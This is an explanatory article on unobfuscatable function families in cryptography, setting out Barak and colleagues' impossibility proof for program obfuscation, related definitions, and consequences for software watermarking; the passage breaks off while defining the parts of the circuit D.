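# Unobfuscatable Function Families: Secrets Readable from Any Code but Hidden from Queries

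## Programs, functions and obfuscation

In cryptography, an unobfuscatable function family is a collection of functions, each with a secret that can be computed quickly from any program for the function, however scrambled, but not by someone who can only choose inputs and see the outputs. In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that such families exist, on the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute and hard to undo. They were studying program obfuscation, which rewrites software so that it works as before but its code makes no sense to a reader. They used the families to prove that no general method of obfuscation can meet the most natural standard for it. The difference between having a program and only being able to use it also matters for neural networks, because an inspector may or may not get to see a network's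 weights.

### One function, many programs

A mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. For example, the function that takes two bits and returns 1 only when both are 1 is a table of four rows. A program is a procedure for computing the outputs, and any number of programs can compute the same function. A single AND gate computes the four-row table. So does a circuit that inverts both bits, takes their OR and inverts the result. Adding fifty gates that don't affect the output to either circuit gives another program for the same function.

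A circuit is one of the simplest kinds of program. It is a list of AND, OR and NOT gates for inputs of one fixed length, in which each gate reads input bits or the results of earlier gates. Barak and colleagues write that a circuit C computes a function f when C(x) = f(x) for every input x. Any circuit or program that does so is an implementation of f. A circuit takes the same number of steps on every input, so an observer learns nothing from its running time. For general programs, the definitions have to let an outsider set a time limit and find out whether the program finished, because anyone with the code could do the same.

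Query access, or black-box access, is the ability to choose inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. A customer of a web service has this kind of access. Code access, or white-box access, is possession of an implementation. Anyone with code access also has query access, since they can run the code. They can also read the gates, change them, or feed the whole circuit as data into another program. Barak and colleagues identify this last ability as the essence of all their impossibility proofs, because a program is a short description of the function, and one can compute on that description. The table of a function on 128 input bits has 2^128 rows, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a querier sees only the rows they ask for, while a circuit for the same function may have a few thousand gates.

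Some functions can be learned so completely from queries that having their code adds nothing. *Zero-Knowledge and Code Obfuscation* (Hada, 2000) gives the example f_s(x) = x XOR s, which flips the bits of x wherever the fixed string s has a 1. One query at the all-zeros input returns s, which is enough to write a program for the whole function, so the function is exactly learnable. A point function, by contrast, can be nearly impossible to learn from queries. It returns zero everywhere except at one input, and if that input is a random 128-bit string, a million queries have about a 3 in 10^33 chance of finding it.

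### "Quickly" and "hardly ever"

Cryptographers make such statements precise by attaching a number k, the security parameter, to every construction. It is typically the length of a key in bits, and the designer can raise it. An algorithm, which may make random choices, is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k. An algorithm that takes k³ steps, about two million at k = 128, is efficient, but one that tries all 2^k keys is not.

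A probability is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, it is below 1/p(k) once k is large enough. The chance of guessing a k-bit key in one try, 2^−k, is negligible, whereas 1/k^100 is not, even though it is smaller than 2^−k at small k. By k = 1000, 1/k^100 is the larger of the two, since 2^1000 is about 10^301 and 1000^100 is 10^300. This fits the definition of efficiency because an attacker who repeats an attack with a negligible chance of success polynomially many times still has only a negligible chance of succeeding. Both definitions describe growth, so they do not by themselves determine what happens at a particular key length.

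The hardness in these proofs comes from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Diffie and Hellman (1976) explain them in *New Directions in Cryptography* with the login procedure of a shared computer. The machine stores f(PW) instead of the password PW, applies f to whatever a user types, and compares the results. A thief who steals the stored values would have to invert f to log in. Their candidate for f is exponentiation modulo a prime q, Y = a^X mod q for a fixed a. For a 200-bit prime, computing Y from X takes at most 400 multiplications, while recovering X from Y took about 2^100 (10^30) operations by the best method they knew. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

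Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function is a keyed function that no efficient querier without the key can tell from a random one, meaning a function whose every output was chosen by coin tosses. The usual practical stand-in is a block cipher such as AES under a hidden key. No efficient querier can learn a pseudorandom function, even approximately, because a program that predicted its values at fresh inputs would distinguish it from a random function, whose values nobody can predict. This guarantee holds only as long as the key stays hidden. Hada points out that the function may stop looking random to an adversary who receives code with the key embedded in it, and he presents obfuscation as the desired remedy.

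### What an obfuscator must do

An obfuscator O is an algorithm that takes a circuit C and returns another circuit O(C). Barak and colleagues set three conditions.

O(C) must compute the same function as C and be at most polynomially larger than C. Without the size limit, the obfuscator could output the function's complete table, which contains only inputs and outputs but is exponentially long.

The remaining condition concerns secrecy. Suppose, to take an example from the same paper, that Alice finds a fast way of factoring large numbers. She would like to sell Bob a program that breaks the RSA cryptosystem and uses her method inside, without selling him the method. What she wants is for Bob to be no better off with the program than with a sealed box that answers his queries. This is the virtual black box condition. In symbols, for every efficient adversary A there are an efficient simulator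 S and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit C,

| Pr( A(O(C)) = 1 ) − Pr( S^C(1^|C|) = 1 ) | ≤ α(|C|).

On the left, A receives the text of the obfuscated circuit, processes it in any way, and outputs 1 or something else. The notation S^C means that S has only query access to C. The input 1^|C| is a string of |C| ones, which gives S the size of the circuit and lets its running time grow with that size. The probabilities are over the random choices of A, S and O. The size of C also serves as the security parameter, so a user can increase security by adding idle gates before obfuscating. S may depend on A, but the same S must work for every circuit C.

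A password checker illustrates the condition. It is a point function, returning 1 on the right password and 0 on everything else. If the "obfuscated" checker contains the password in plain text, A can read it and output its first bit. A then outputs 1 with probability 1 when the password begins with 1, and with probability 0 when it begins with 0. A simulator with query access receives only 0s in both cases, except with negligible probability, so its own probability of outputting 1 is almost the same in both. In at least one case that probability differs from A's by at least about a half, so the plain-text checker does not meet the condition.

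Storing f(PW) for a one-way f, as in the login procedure of 1976, is better but may still leak information about the password, because a function can be hard to invert and still reveal the first bit of its input. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007), describe a version by Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai that meets the virtual black box condition in an idealised setting where everybody can query one truly random function R. The checker stores R(PW) and accepts an input x when R(x) = R(PW). So, at least in that model, some functions that cannot be learned from queries can be obfuscated, and the open question in 2001 was whether every circuit could be.

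### Why the adversary gets only one bit

The formula compares single bits of output, which seems narrow for a condition meant to cover "anything" an adversary can compute. The obvious stronger version would let A produce output of any length and require S to produce output that no efficient test can distinguish from A's.

That version fails trivially, because A can print the obfuscated circuit it received, unchanged. To match this, S would have to produce a working program for the function using only queries, which is infeasible for a pseudorandom function. A test that runs the printed program on many random inputs and compares the answers with those of C would detect S's failure. No obfuscator can prevent this, since A only copies the program and does not need to analyze it.

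Hada had run into this problem a year earlier, after first trying a definition that was too weak. It required only that the simulator's output look like the adversary's, for a function with a randomly chosen key. A simulator can do this without any queries by picking its own key, obfuscating the corresponding function and running the adversary on the result, so every obfuscator meets the definition. To rule this out, Hada included the obfuscated code alongside the output in the comparison. But then no obfuscator could meet the definition for functions that can't be learned from queries, because an adversary can copy its input. He settled for defining security against one specified adversary at a time.

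Barak and colleagues still considered all efficient adversaries but shortened the output. They list four versions of the condition, each weaker than the one before. In the first, the simulator must imitate the adversary's entire output. In the second, it must produce, about as often as the adversary does, some output that stands in a given relation to the original program, such as agreeing with it on most inputs. In the third, it must compute a given function of the program. In the fourth, which is what the formula above amounts to, it must only answer a given yes-or-no question about the program as well as the adversary can. Copying defeats the first two versions. It does not obviously defeat the fourth, because if the seventeenth bit of the obfuscated text looks like a coin toss, a simulator can toss a coin to imitate an adversary that outputs this bit.

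The weakest condition best suited their aim of proving impossibility, because an obfuscator that cannot protect even one bit cannot protect more. They add that this condition would be too weak for most of the applications people had in mind, so the negative result does not depend on an overly demanding definition.

### From the one-way compiler to 2012

The hope for obfuscation is as old as public-key cryptography. In 1976, Diffie and Hellman were looking for an encryption program that its owner could publish without letting anyone work out how to decrypt. One route they proposed was a "one-way compiler", which would turn a readable program into machine code so confusing that no one could reverse the process. They observed that other people's machine code can be hard to understand even when it isn't deliberately confusing. They also noted that the encryption function must be too complicated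 to identify from input-output pairs, which is the proviso about learnable functions.

Programmers developed many tricks for scrambling code, none with a proof of security. One early theoretical warning came in 1998, when Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed protocols that are secure when all parties can query a random function but insecure when they instead hold the description of any actual function. In 2000, Hada defined obfuscation and showed that if a certain kind of zero-knowledge protocol exists (a protocol that convinces someone of a fact and reveals nothing else), then no obfuscator for pseudorandom functions meets his definition. He wrote that he did not know whether this conclusion was reasonable.

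The 2001 paper, presented at the CRYPTO conference, removed that doubt for general-purpose obfuscation. Its function families have a one-bit secret. The full article, published in the *Journal of the ACM* in April 2012, gives a stronger result, in which the entire original circuit can be recovered from any circuit that computes the same function. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and do not claim that every useful program resists obfuscation.

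"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" (2001) also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. An indistinguishability obfuscator must still preserve the function and respect the limit on size, but a different guarantee replaces the virtual black box condition. For any two circuits of equal size that compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than negligible advantage. There is no guarantee for circuits that compute different functions. The paper's impossibility result does not rule out this kind of obfuscator, because if every implementation of a function reveals a secret, both circuits reveal the same one, and knowing it does not help anyone tell them apart.

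Barak and colleagues describe an obfuscator that meets this definition but is too slow to use. It goes through all circuits of the same size as C in alphabetical order and outputs the first that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size therefore produce the same result, but the search takes exponential time. Goldwasser and Rothblum objected that the definition gives no intuitive assurance that anything stays hidden, since the first such circuit may be quite revealing. They then proved that, for efficient obfuscators, the definition is equivalent to a clearer one, which requires that whatever an efficient algorithm can learn from the obfuscated circuit, an efficient algorithm could also have learned from any other circuit of the same size for the same function.

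## What makes a function family unobfuscatable

An obfuscated circuit for a function is still a circuit for that function, so an efficient algorithm can learn from it anything that the algorithm can learn from every circuit for the function. Barak and colleagues (2012) define an unobfuscatable family by three conditions.

### The definition

The definition starts from a probability distribution H_k for each value of the security parameter k. A draw from H_k produces a circuit C, the source code. All circuits for a given k have the same input length and the same output length. The distributions form an unobfuscatable family if they meet these conditions:

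- Efficient computability: every circuit that H_k can produce has size polynomial in k, and an efficient algorithm can make the draw.
- Unlearnability: there is an efficiently computable function π that assigns to each source circuit a string π(C), the secret, which looks random to anyone who has only query access to C. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm S, | Pr( S^C(π(C)) = 1 ) − Pr( S^C(z) = 1 ) | is negligible in k, where C is a random draw from H_k and z is a random string as long as π(C).
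- Reverse-engineerability: there is a polynomial-time algorithm A such that A(C′) = C for every source circuit C and every circuit C′ that computes the same function as C.

Requiring functions to be efficiently computable excludes those whose programs would be too large for anyone to store. A truly random function would be perfectly unlearnable, but almost all such functions have no program much shorter than their complete table.

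Unlearnability means that S cannot do noticeably better than chance in a guessing game. S receives either the real secret or a random string, makes as many queries to C as its running time allows, and has to tell which it received. This is a demanding condition, because recognising a secret is easier than finding it. If S could compute the secret one time in a hundred, it could do noticeably better than chance by comparing its result with the string. Even if S could only guess the seventh bit of the secret correctly 51 percent of the time, it could answer "real" whenever its guess matched the seventh bit of the string. It would then answer "real" 51 percent of the time when given the real secret and 50 percent of the time when given a random string.

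The source code itself could not serve as the secret in this game, because anyone who receives a candidate for C can run it on a few inputs and compare the results with the answers to queries. The definition therefore includes π, which takes the source and computes a secret that a querier cannot check. An extractor for the secret first runs A to rebuild C from whatever circuit it receives, then applies π to C.

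The circuit has to be drawn at random because S could otherwise have one particular circuit's secret stored inside it. Stored secrets do not help S when the draw is from a family with exponentially many secrets. So S has to fail on average, whereas A has to succeed on every member of the family.

The 2001 definition, by Barak and colleagues, is less demanding. It attaches a one-bit secret π(f) to each function f. No efficient querier may guess the secret with probability more than negligibly above 1/2, and a single efficient algorithm must compute it from any circuit for f, but need not rebuild the source. A family that meets the 2012 definition also meets this one, with the first bit of π(C) as the secret. The reverse does not follow, since an algorithm that extracts one bit from a circuit may be unable to reconstruct anything else. Both kinds of family exist if one-way functions exist.

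### One extractor for every implementation

The reverse-engineerability condition requires a single algorithm A that works for every source circuit C and every implementation C′ of it. If A could be chosen separately for each C′, the condition would always hold, because A could have the right C stored inside it and print it without reading its input.

A is fixed before the obfuscator is designed, so the designer may study A in detail and still be unable to defeat it. Even with unlimited computing time, a designer who searched every circuit of up to a million gates that computes the function would find none on which A fails, because the condition covers them all. Barak and colleagues stress that the original can be recovered from the code of any equivalent circuit, whatever method of scrambling produced it.

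The designer could make extraction impractical only by making the circuit enormous. In the family that Barak and colleagues construct, extraction takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of C′, so doubling the size of the scrambled circuit makes extraction about four times slower. A would need exponential time for a circuit as long as the function's complete table, but the limit on an obfuscator's output size excludes such circuits.

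The obfuscator cannot hide even one bit from one adversary, with both chosen in advance. Let B be the adversary that runs A on the obfuscated circuit to compute the secret, then outputs the secret's first bit. B is always right, so under the virtual black box condition, a simulator with query access would have to output the right bit almost always, for every C in the family. But unlearnability means that on a random C, the simulator is right with probability at most negligibly above 1/2.

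Barak and colleagues add that obfuscation remains impossible even if it only has to succeed on a non-negligible fraction of the family, say one member in a thousand. A one-bit secret is too short to prove this, because a simulator that always answers 0 is right for about half of the members, but twenty bits are enough. Suppose that twenty adversaries each output one of the first twenty bits of the secret, and that simulators could match all of them on one member in a thousand. Together, the simulators would get all twenty bits right in about one draw in a thousand. They would match a random string only about once in a million draws, so they could tell the secret from a random string.

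### Five families that fall short

The family of linear functions on bits has an extractor but fails unlearnability. For a fixed k-bit string s, the function f_s returns the XOR of the input bits at the positions where s has a 1. If s is 1011, for example, the input 1100 gives 1. On an input whose only 1 is at position i, f_s returns the i-th bit of s, so k queries reveal all of s. An extractor can run any circuit it receives on these k inputs and then write out a standard circuit for f_s, but a querier can do the same.

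A function can be impossible to learn from queries even when its secret is easy to find. Let g return a random string s, the secret, at the all-zeros input and the values of a pseudorandom function everywhere else. No efficient querier can write a program for g, but one query at the all-zeros input returns s. So unlearnability is again not enough, and the secret itself must also be hard to find from queries.

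Suppose next that the secret is a comment in the code. Circuits have no comments, but a designer can encode a random string in gates that don't affect the output. A querier can learn nothing about this string, even with unlimited time, so unlearnability holds. Reverse-engineerability fails, because another implementation of the same function may lack those gates or contain different ones.

If the family contained two circuits, C1 and C2, that computed the same function but carried different comments, then the algorithm A, given C1, would have to output both C1 and C2, which is impossible. So in an unobfuscatable family, each function has exactly one source circuit. The definition allows the secret π to depend on the source code, but since the function determines the source code, it also determines π.

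Pseudorandomness alone does not guarantee that a function family is unobfuscatable. It ensures that no efficient querier can find the key, but it places no requirement on the code. A textbook program for AES stores the key where anyone can read it, but an extractor would have to recover the key from every other program for the same function too. Barak and colleagues construct special pseudorandom functions whose key an efficient algorithm can compute from any program for them. For an ordinary pseudorandom function, reverse-engineerability would need a separate proof.

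The last case is a point function that returns 1 only at a random string α, with the first bit of α as the secret. An efficient querier will almost certainly see only 0s and can guess the bit hardly better than chance. The obvious circuit compares the input with α bit by bit, so anyone can read α from it. But an extractor would have to recover α from every circuit that computes the function, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the one input at which a circuit returns 1.

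There is also reason to think that no such extractor exists. Diffie and Hellman's candidate for a one-way function was exponentiation modulo a prime q. Let a be a base whose powers run through all the remainders from 1 to q − 1, and consider a checker that stores only Y = a^α mod q. It accepts x if x lies between 1 and q − 1 and a^x mod q equals Y. Only α passes, so the checker implements a point function, and anyone who knows Y can write it without knowing α. An algorithm that turned this checker back into the plain circuit would compute α from Y and so invert the exponentiation. If that is infeasible, point functions alone are not reverse-engineerable. Barak and colleagues therefore combine a point function with a second function that makes α recoverable from the code.

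### Learnable functions and the cost of the secret

The linear function fails because it is exactly learnable, meaning a querier can write a program for the whole function. The extractor works on every implementation, so the querier can run it on that program and recover the secret, just as someone who received the code could. The same is true of every exactly learnable family, so no such family can hide a secret of this kind from queries. For a neural network, the corresponding premise is that queries are not enough to copy it.

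Barak and colleagues point out that exactly learnable families are also trivially obfuscatable. The obfuscator runs the learning algorithm, answers its queries using C, and outputs the resulting program. A simulator can produce the same program from queries and then run any adversary on it. This meets even the strongest version of the virtual black box condition, in which the simulator has to imitate the adversary's entire output.

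A function family can be hard to learn without being unobfuscatable, as the pseudorandom function and the point function show. The learning also has to be exact. A program that always returns 0 agrees with a point function on every input but one, so anyone can approximate the function without any queries. But that program does not contain α, so no extractor could get α from it.

The querier and the holder of the code differ in how much computation they need to find the secret. A querier with unlimited time could ask for every row of the table and work out the secret, because the table determines the function, which determines the source circuit, which determines the secret. The querier could use the same extractor, A, by converting the table into a huge circuit and running A on it. This would take time polynomial in the length of the table, which is exponential in the input length. However,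 even the complete table would not reveal the comment hidden in idle gates.

Depending on the function, finding the secret through queries can take too many queries or too much computation. Finding the special input of a 128-bit point function takes about 2^127 queries on average, and faster computers do not reduce that number. With a pseudorandom function that has a 128-bit key and 128-bit outputs, two or three queries normally give enough information to determine the key, but finding it by exhaustive search can take up to 2^128 trials. In an unobfuscatable family, anyone who has an implementation of the function can find the secret without this kind of work.

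### Watermarks that cannot survive a rewrite

One consequence concerns software watermarks. A seller might hide the buyer's name in each copy of a program to trace pirated copies, and would want the mark to be impossible to remove without damaging the program. Barak and colleagues formalise this for marks that leave the function unchanged. A marking algorithm takes a circuit C, a message and a key K, and returns a circuit that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. A second algorithm uses K to read the message from the marked circuit. Given any circuit fixed before K is chosen, the second algorithm must report no mark, except with negligible probability over the choice of K.

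The mark must also be hard to remove. No scheme can protect an exactly learnable function, because anyone can learn the function from queries and write a fresh, unmarked program. The definition therefore requires only that removing the mark be no easier than writing the program from queries. An attacker receives the marked circuit and succeeds by producing an equivalent circuit without the message. A querier has only query access to C and succeeds by producing any equivalent circuit. For every efficient attacker, there must be an efficient querier who succeeds almost as often.

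If one-way functions exist, no scheme meets these requirements for all circuits. The proof takes C from an unobfuscatable family and lets the attacker run A on the marked circuit. The marked circuit computes the same function as C, so A returns C itself. Since C does not depend on K, it almost certainly carries no mark, and the attack almost always succeeds. The querier almost never succeeds, because if it produced an equivalent circuit, it could run A on that circuit and compute the secret, which unlearnability rules out. For efficient schemes the result needs no assumption, because Barak and colleagues show that an efficient scheme would provide a one-way function.

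The theorem does not cover schemes for selected functions, and it leaves open whether a much weaker guarantee is possible for all circuits. Barak and colleagues consider the weakest guarantee they can formulate, which requires only that every attacker fail noticeably often on at least one program and message. Even this is incompatible with efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, provided the length of a marked circuit depends only on the length of the original. Suppose the unmarked circuit is padded to the same length as the marked one and both are obfuscated. The two circuits compute the same function, so no efficient algorithm can tell the results apart. The reading algorithm almost never finds a mark in the obfuscated unmarked circuit, so it almost never finds one in the obfuscated marked circuit either. An attacker can therefore remove the watermark by obfuscating the marked circuit.

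These results apply to marks that leave every output unchanged. Barak and colleagues suggest that a scheme could instead change the function's value at a random input and use an obfuscator to hide the change. Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2015) do something similar for pseudorandom functions in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*. In outline, their marked program returns a special value at an input derived from secret test points and the correct value elsewhere. The mark is then part of the function the program computes, so a rewrite that preserves the function also preserves the mark. In *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions*, Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis credit Cohen and colleagues with the first positive results on watermarking, which used indistinguishability obfuscation to mark certain pseudorandom functions. According to Cohen and colleagues, an attacker who holds the marked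 program cannot produce an unmarked one that is correct on even a small fraction of the inputs.

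## Extracting the secret by running a program on itself

A point function alone can hide its special input α even from someone who has the code. Barak and colleagues' simplest construction therefore adds a second program that contains α and runs other programs on that input. Anyone with code for both can give the point function's code to the second program and obtain a bit that a querier can't find.

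This version of the argument is about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general computer program. Unlike a circuit, a Turing machine takes inputs of any length, so it can read the code of any other program.

### Three programs

Choose two k-bit strings, α and β, at random and define three programs:

- C_{α,β} returns β on input α, and k zeros on every other input.
- D_{α,β} takes the code of a program P, runs P on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.
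- Z returns k zeros on every input.

Suppose k = 4, α = 1011 and β = 0110. Then C returns 0110 on input 1011 and 0000 on the other fifteen inputs. If D receives a program that flips every bit of its input, it runs the program on 1011, gets 0100 and returns 0. If it receives a program that XORs its input with 1101, it gets 0110 and returns 1, although that program disagrees with C on 14 of the other fifteen inputs. D checks programs at only one input, which is enough as long as nobody outside knows which input it is.

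The blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) describes the same pair using passwords. One program outputs a second password when given the first. The other takes a program as input, runs it on the first password, and releases a secret bit if it outputs the second.

### With the code

Let C′ and D′ be any implementations of C and D, however heavily obfuscated. Someone who holds the code runs D′ on the text of C′. Since D′ computes the same function as D, the result is D(C′). D runs C′ on α. Since C′ computes the same function as C, it returns β, and D returns 1. So D′(C′) = 1 for every choice of α and β.

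Both steps rely only on the obfuscator preserving the function, so the holder never has to find α or β in the code. Suppose the seller replaces C with a program that stores a one-way hash of α and a copy of β encrypted with α as the key. Someone reading that program might not be able to recover either string. But D contains α, so it can still run the program on α and get β.

If the holder instead gets Z′, an implementation of the all-zero program Z, in place of C′, then D′(Z′) is 1 only if β consists of k zeros, which has probability 2^−k. In that case C and Z are the same function, so no test could tell them apart. (Barak and colleagues' 2001 version gave the probability that D′(Z′) is 1 as 0, overlooking the all-zero β.) For every other β, the holder can tell with certainty whether the program that came with D′ computes C or Z.

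### With queries only

A querier has access either to C and D or to Z and D, and has to find out which. They may send the first program any string and send D any code they can write. They need a query that gets a nonzero answer.

There are 2^(2k) possible pairs (α, β), all equally likely. A query x to C can get a nonzero answer only if α = x, which holds for 2^k pairs. A query P to D gets the answer 1 only if P(α) = β. P has at most one result for each α, so this holds for at most 2^k pairs. Each query therefore succeeds on at most a 1/2^k fraction of the pairs.

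Choosing later queries in the light of earlier answers doesn't help, because until the first success every answer is zero. The querier could write down the whole list of queries in advance, assuming zeros throughout, and would depart from it only after a success. The chance that any of q queries succeeds is therefore at most q/2^k. If none does, the querier has seen the same zeros in both cases and has to give the same verdict. For any querier S that makes q queries,

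| Pr( S^{C,D} = 1 ) − Pr( S^{Z,D} = 1 ) | ≤ q/2^k,

where the probabilities are over α, β and the random choices of S.

For k = 128 and q = 2^40, about 1.1 trillion queries, the bound is 2^−88, or about 3 in 10^27. Making these queries would take 18 minutes at a billion per second. At that speed, the 2^127 queries needed to raise the bound to one half would take about 5 × 10^21 years.

The bound depends on the number of queries, not on how much the querier computes between them, so the argument does not rely on the existence of one-way functions or any other unproved assumption.

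These probabilities contradict the virtual black box condition, once it is extended to an adversary who receives two obfuscated programs. The adversary who runs D′ on its companion outputs 1 with probability 1 in one case and 2^−k in the other. A simulator that comes within a negligible ε of the adversary in both cases would have to satisfy

1 − 2^−k − 2ε ≤ q/2^k.

For an efficient simulator, q is at most polynomial in k. As k grows, the left side approaches 1 and the right side approaches 0, so no such simulator exists, and therefore no obfuscator can protect every pair of programs.

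### Joining the two programs

The original condition is about a single program, so Barak and colleagues join the two with a selector bit. For functions f_0 and f_1, they define

(f_0 # f_1)(b, x) = f_b(x).

The joined program F = C # D behaves like C when its first input bit is 0 and like D when that bit is 1. The task is to distinguish F from G = Z # D. Each query to F goes to either C or D, so query access to F is equivalent to query access to C and D separately, and the bound q/2^k still applies.

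Anyone with an implementation F′ can split it again. Fixing the selector at 0 gives a program F_0 that computes C, and fixing it at 1 gives F_1, which computes D. Each takes about as much space and time as F′. The extractor then runs F_1 on the text of F_0. The output is 1 if the original was F, and 1 with probability 2^−k if it was G. The simulator fails as before, so no obfuscator for Turing machines can meet the virtual black box condition.

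F_0 and F_1 are the same code with a different first bit, so the extractor is in effect running a program on itself. Zhandry (2016), in *Notes for Lecture 2*, arrives at the construction by asking what someone with the code could do that a querier couldn't. One answer is to run the program on itself, because a querier doesn't have the program's code to submit as an input. But C alone returns zeros when it runs on its own code, unless that code is α, so the construction also needs D. In Zhandry's version, D returns a secret value γ instead of 1. The extractor recovers γ, while a querier who sees only zeros learns nothing about it.

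Block (2026), in *Lecture 19*, omits the selector. His program returns β if its input equals α, returns γ if its input is a program that maps α to β, and otherwise returns an error symbol. Running any implementation on its own text gives γ. A query can now succeed by being either α or a suitable program, so Block's bound for q queries is 2q/2^k. For k = 128 and 2^40 queries, the bound is about 6 in 10^27.

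### Keeping D within a time limit

No program can compute D as defined so far. D must return 0 whenever P fails to produce β on input α, including when P runs forever, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will stop. Barak and colleagues therefore let D run P for a fixed number of steps and return 0 if P hasn't finished by then.

The definition restricts how much an obfuscator can slow C down to exceed D's time limit. For Turing machines, polynomial slowdown covers running time as well as size, so there must be a polynomial p such that whenever the original stops within t steps, the obfuscated version stops within p(t). Barak and colleagues assume that C takes ten steps per bit of input, which is 1,280 steps on α when k = 128. If p(t) = t², the obfuscated C finishes within 1,638,400 steps. If p(t) = t³, it may take up to about 2.1 billion. Since p(10k) is a polynomial in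 k, D can use it as its limit.

D then runs in polynomial time, and so does its obfuscated version. The extractor can therefore have its own time limit, after which it stops and returns 0.

The limit depends on p, so D has to be designed for a particular slowdown. D would reject a program for C that was written to run past the limit before answering. Every obfuscator still fails, because each one has some fixed polynomial p and the proof chooses D to match. But no single D of this kind works on every implementation of C, however slow. Circuits don't have this problem, since evaluating a circuit takes time polynomial in its size.

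Running time can also reveal secrets, because a querier is allowed to learn how long a program takes. If D answered as soon as P finished, a querier could submit a program that stops at once if the first bit of its input is 0 and otherwise idles until the time limit. The delay would reveal the first bit of α, and k such programs would reveal all of it. D must therefore use its full time allowance whatever P does. For the same reason, C must take as long on α as on any other input of the same length, and Z must take as long as C.

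An obfuscator can't defeat the extractor by making the code very short either, even though a shorter input gives an efficient algorithm less time to run. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, and almost all of the 2^(2k) pairs (α, β) give different functions, so only a negligible fraction of these functions can have an implementation that short.

### Is it only self-reference?

Block calls the step of running a program on itself "a diagonalization trick". Diagonalization is the technique of applying something to its own description, as in the usual proof that no algorithm can decide whether programs stop. One might suspect that the whole result is only a paradox about programs that refer to themselves and has no bearing on code in general.

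The two-program version shows that self-reference isn't essential. In it, D takes a separate program, C, as input, as a virus scanner or compiler would, and neither C nor D refers to itself. The program seems to run on itself only because the definition of obfuscation applies to one program at a time, so C and D have to be combined into one.

The proof relies on the ability to compute on a program as a short description of its function, which Barak and colleagues make central to all their impossibility proofs. D takes such descriptions as input. Anyone who holds code for C, however badly scrambled, can give that code to D. Someone with only query access can send D any program, but they need one that maps α to β, and the zeros they have received from C don't help them write it.

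The argument depends on C being hard to learn from queries, and self-reference alone is not enough. Suppose we replace C with Hada's example of an exactly learnable function, f_s(x) = x XOR s, for a random string s, and let D return 1 for programs that map α to α XOR s. The holder can still run one program on the other and get 1, but this is no longer an advantage over the querier, who can learn s from a single query, write a program for f_s, and submit it to D to get 1 as well.

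Another objection is that nobody would write such a program. *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* anticipates that readers will find the example "mildly ridiculous" and replies that many useful programs can't be obfuscated either, particularly as parts of real systems. The theorem doesn't depend on this reply, since one family of counterexamples rules out a method that works for every program. But C and D alone don't show whether a program written for an ordinary purpose has such a secret.

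### Why circuits need something more

The theorem that Turing machines can't be obfuscated leaves open whether circuits can be. Barak and colleagues show that an obfuscator for Turing machines would yield one for circuits, but they don't claim the converse. The proof also doesn't carry over directly, because a circuit has a fixed input length, so D can only accept programs whose descriptions fit within it.

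When the two circuits are obfuscated separately, it is easy to make D's input long enough to hold a description of C′. For k = 128, C needs about 300 gates. If the obfuscator at most squares the size of a circuit, C′ has at most 90,000 gates. Describing each gate takes about 34 bits, most of them to identify the two wires it reads, so the whole description is about 3 million bits. The designer gives D an input of that length and pads shorter descriptions to fit. Making D larger doesn't affect the size of C′, so the two-program proof works.

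In the joined circuit F = C # D, the two sizes depend on each other. D needs roughly 3 million gates to read a 3-million-bit input, and F contains D. When the holder fixes the selector of F′ at 0, the resulting circuit F_0 computes C but may still contain all the gates of F′. With 3 million gates, its description would be about 140 million bits long, far too long for D. Extending D's input to 140 million bits would make F and F_0 larger too, so the description is always longer than D's input, even before the obfuscator adds any gates.

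Someone holding the original circuit for F could delete D's gates and keep the small circuit for C. But an obfuscator may have mixed the gates of the two parts, and nobody knows an efficient general method for reducing a circuit to its smallest equivalent. Barak and colleagues therefore change D so that the holder can evaluate F_0 one gate at a time on an encrypted copy of α. F_0 then no longer has to fit into D's input, but the construction requires one-way functions.

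## Building the family from circuits with encrypted evaluation

The joined circuit F = C # D was too large to be an input to its own D. Barak and colleagues solve this with a new D that never receives a whole circuit. It supplies α in encrypted form and performs single gate operations on encrypted bits. Anyone with a circuit's gate list can therefore compute the circuit's encrypted output on α gate by gate. If that output decrypts to β, D releases α.

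The central lemma of the proof states that if one-way functions exist, then for all α and β there are circuits D with these properties:

- D has size polynomial in k, and an efficient algorithm can generate it from α and β.
- A single efficient algorithm, given the gates of any circuit P with P(α) = β and query access to D, returns α. P may be much larger than D's input.
- If α and β are random, no efficient querier with access to D can output α, except with negligible probability.

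### Encrypting a single bit

D needs a way of encrypting single bits under a secret key K. The standard scheme is

Enc_K(b) = (r, f_K(r) XOR b),

where f_K is a pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs and r is a string of k random bits, chosen afresh for each encryption. The bit f_K(r) masks b. Anyone with K can recompute the mask from r and remove it:

Dec_K(r, s) = f_K(r) XOR s.

The random string r gives each bit 2^k possible encryptions. Without it, 0 and 1 would each have only one encryption, and anyone who knew which bit a single ciphertext encrypted could read all the others. To an efficient algorithm without K, the mask for a new r looks like a random bit, so the ciphertext looks the same whether b is 0 or 1.

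The proof requires the encryption scheme to be CCA1 secure, which means that no efficient attacker can do more than negligibly better than chance in the following test. The attacker first obtains encryptions of any bits and decryptions of any ciphertexts. The attacker then receives a challenge, which is an encryption of either 0 or 1, and has to tell which. After that, the attacker can still obtain encryptions but no more decryptions. The scheme above is CCA1 secure because the random string in the challenge almost certainly never came up before, so the earlier answers don't reveal its mask.

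The scheme would not be secure if an attacker could request decryptions after receiving the challenge (r, s), because the decryption of (r, 1 − s) is the opposite of the hidden bit. The proof that D hides α has to work around this weakness.

### The three parts of D

D joins three functions, and a selector in the input chooses between them:

- E_{K,α}(i) = Enc_K(α_i), where α_i is the i-th bit of α.
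- Hom_K(c, d, op) = Enc_K(Dec_K(c) op Dec_K(d)).
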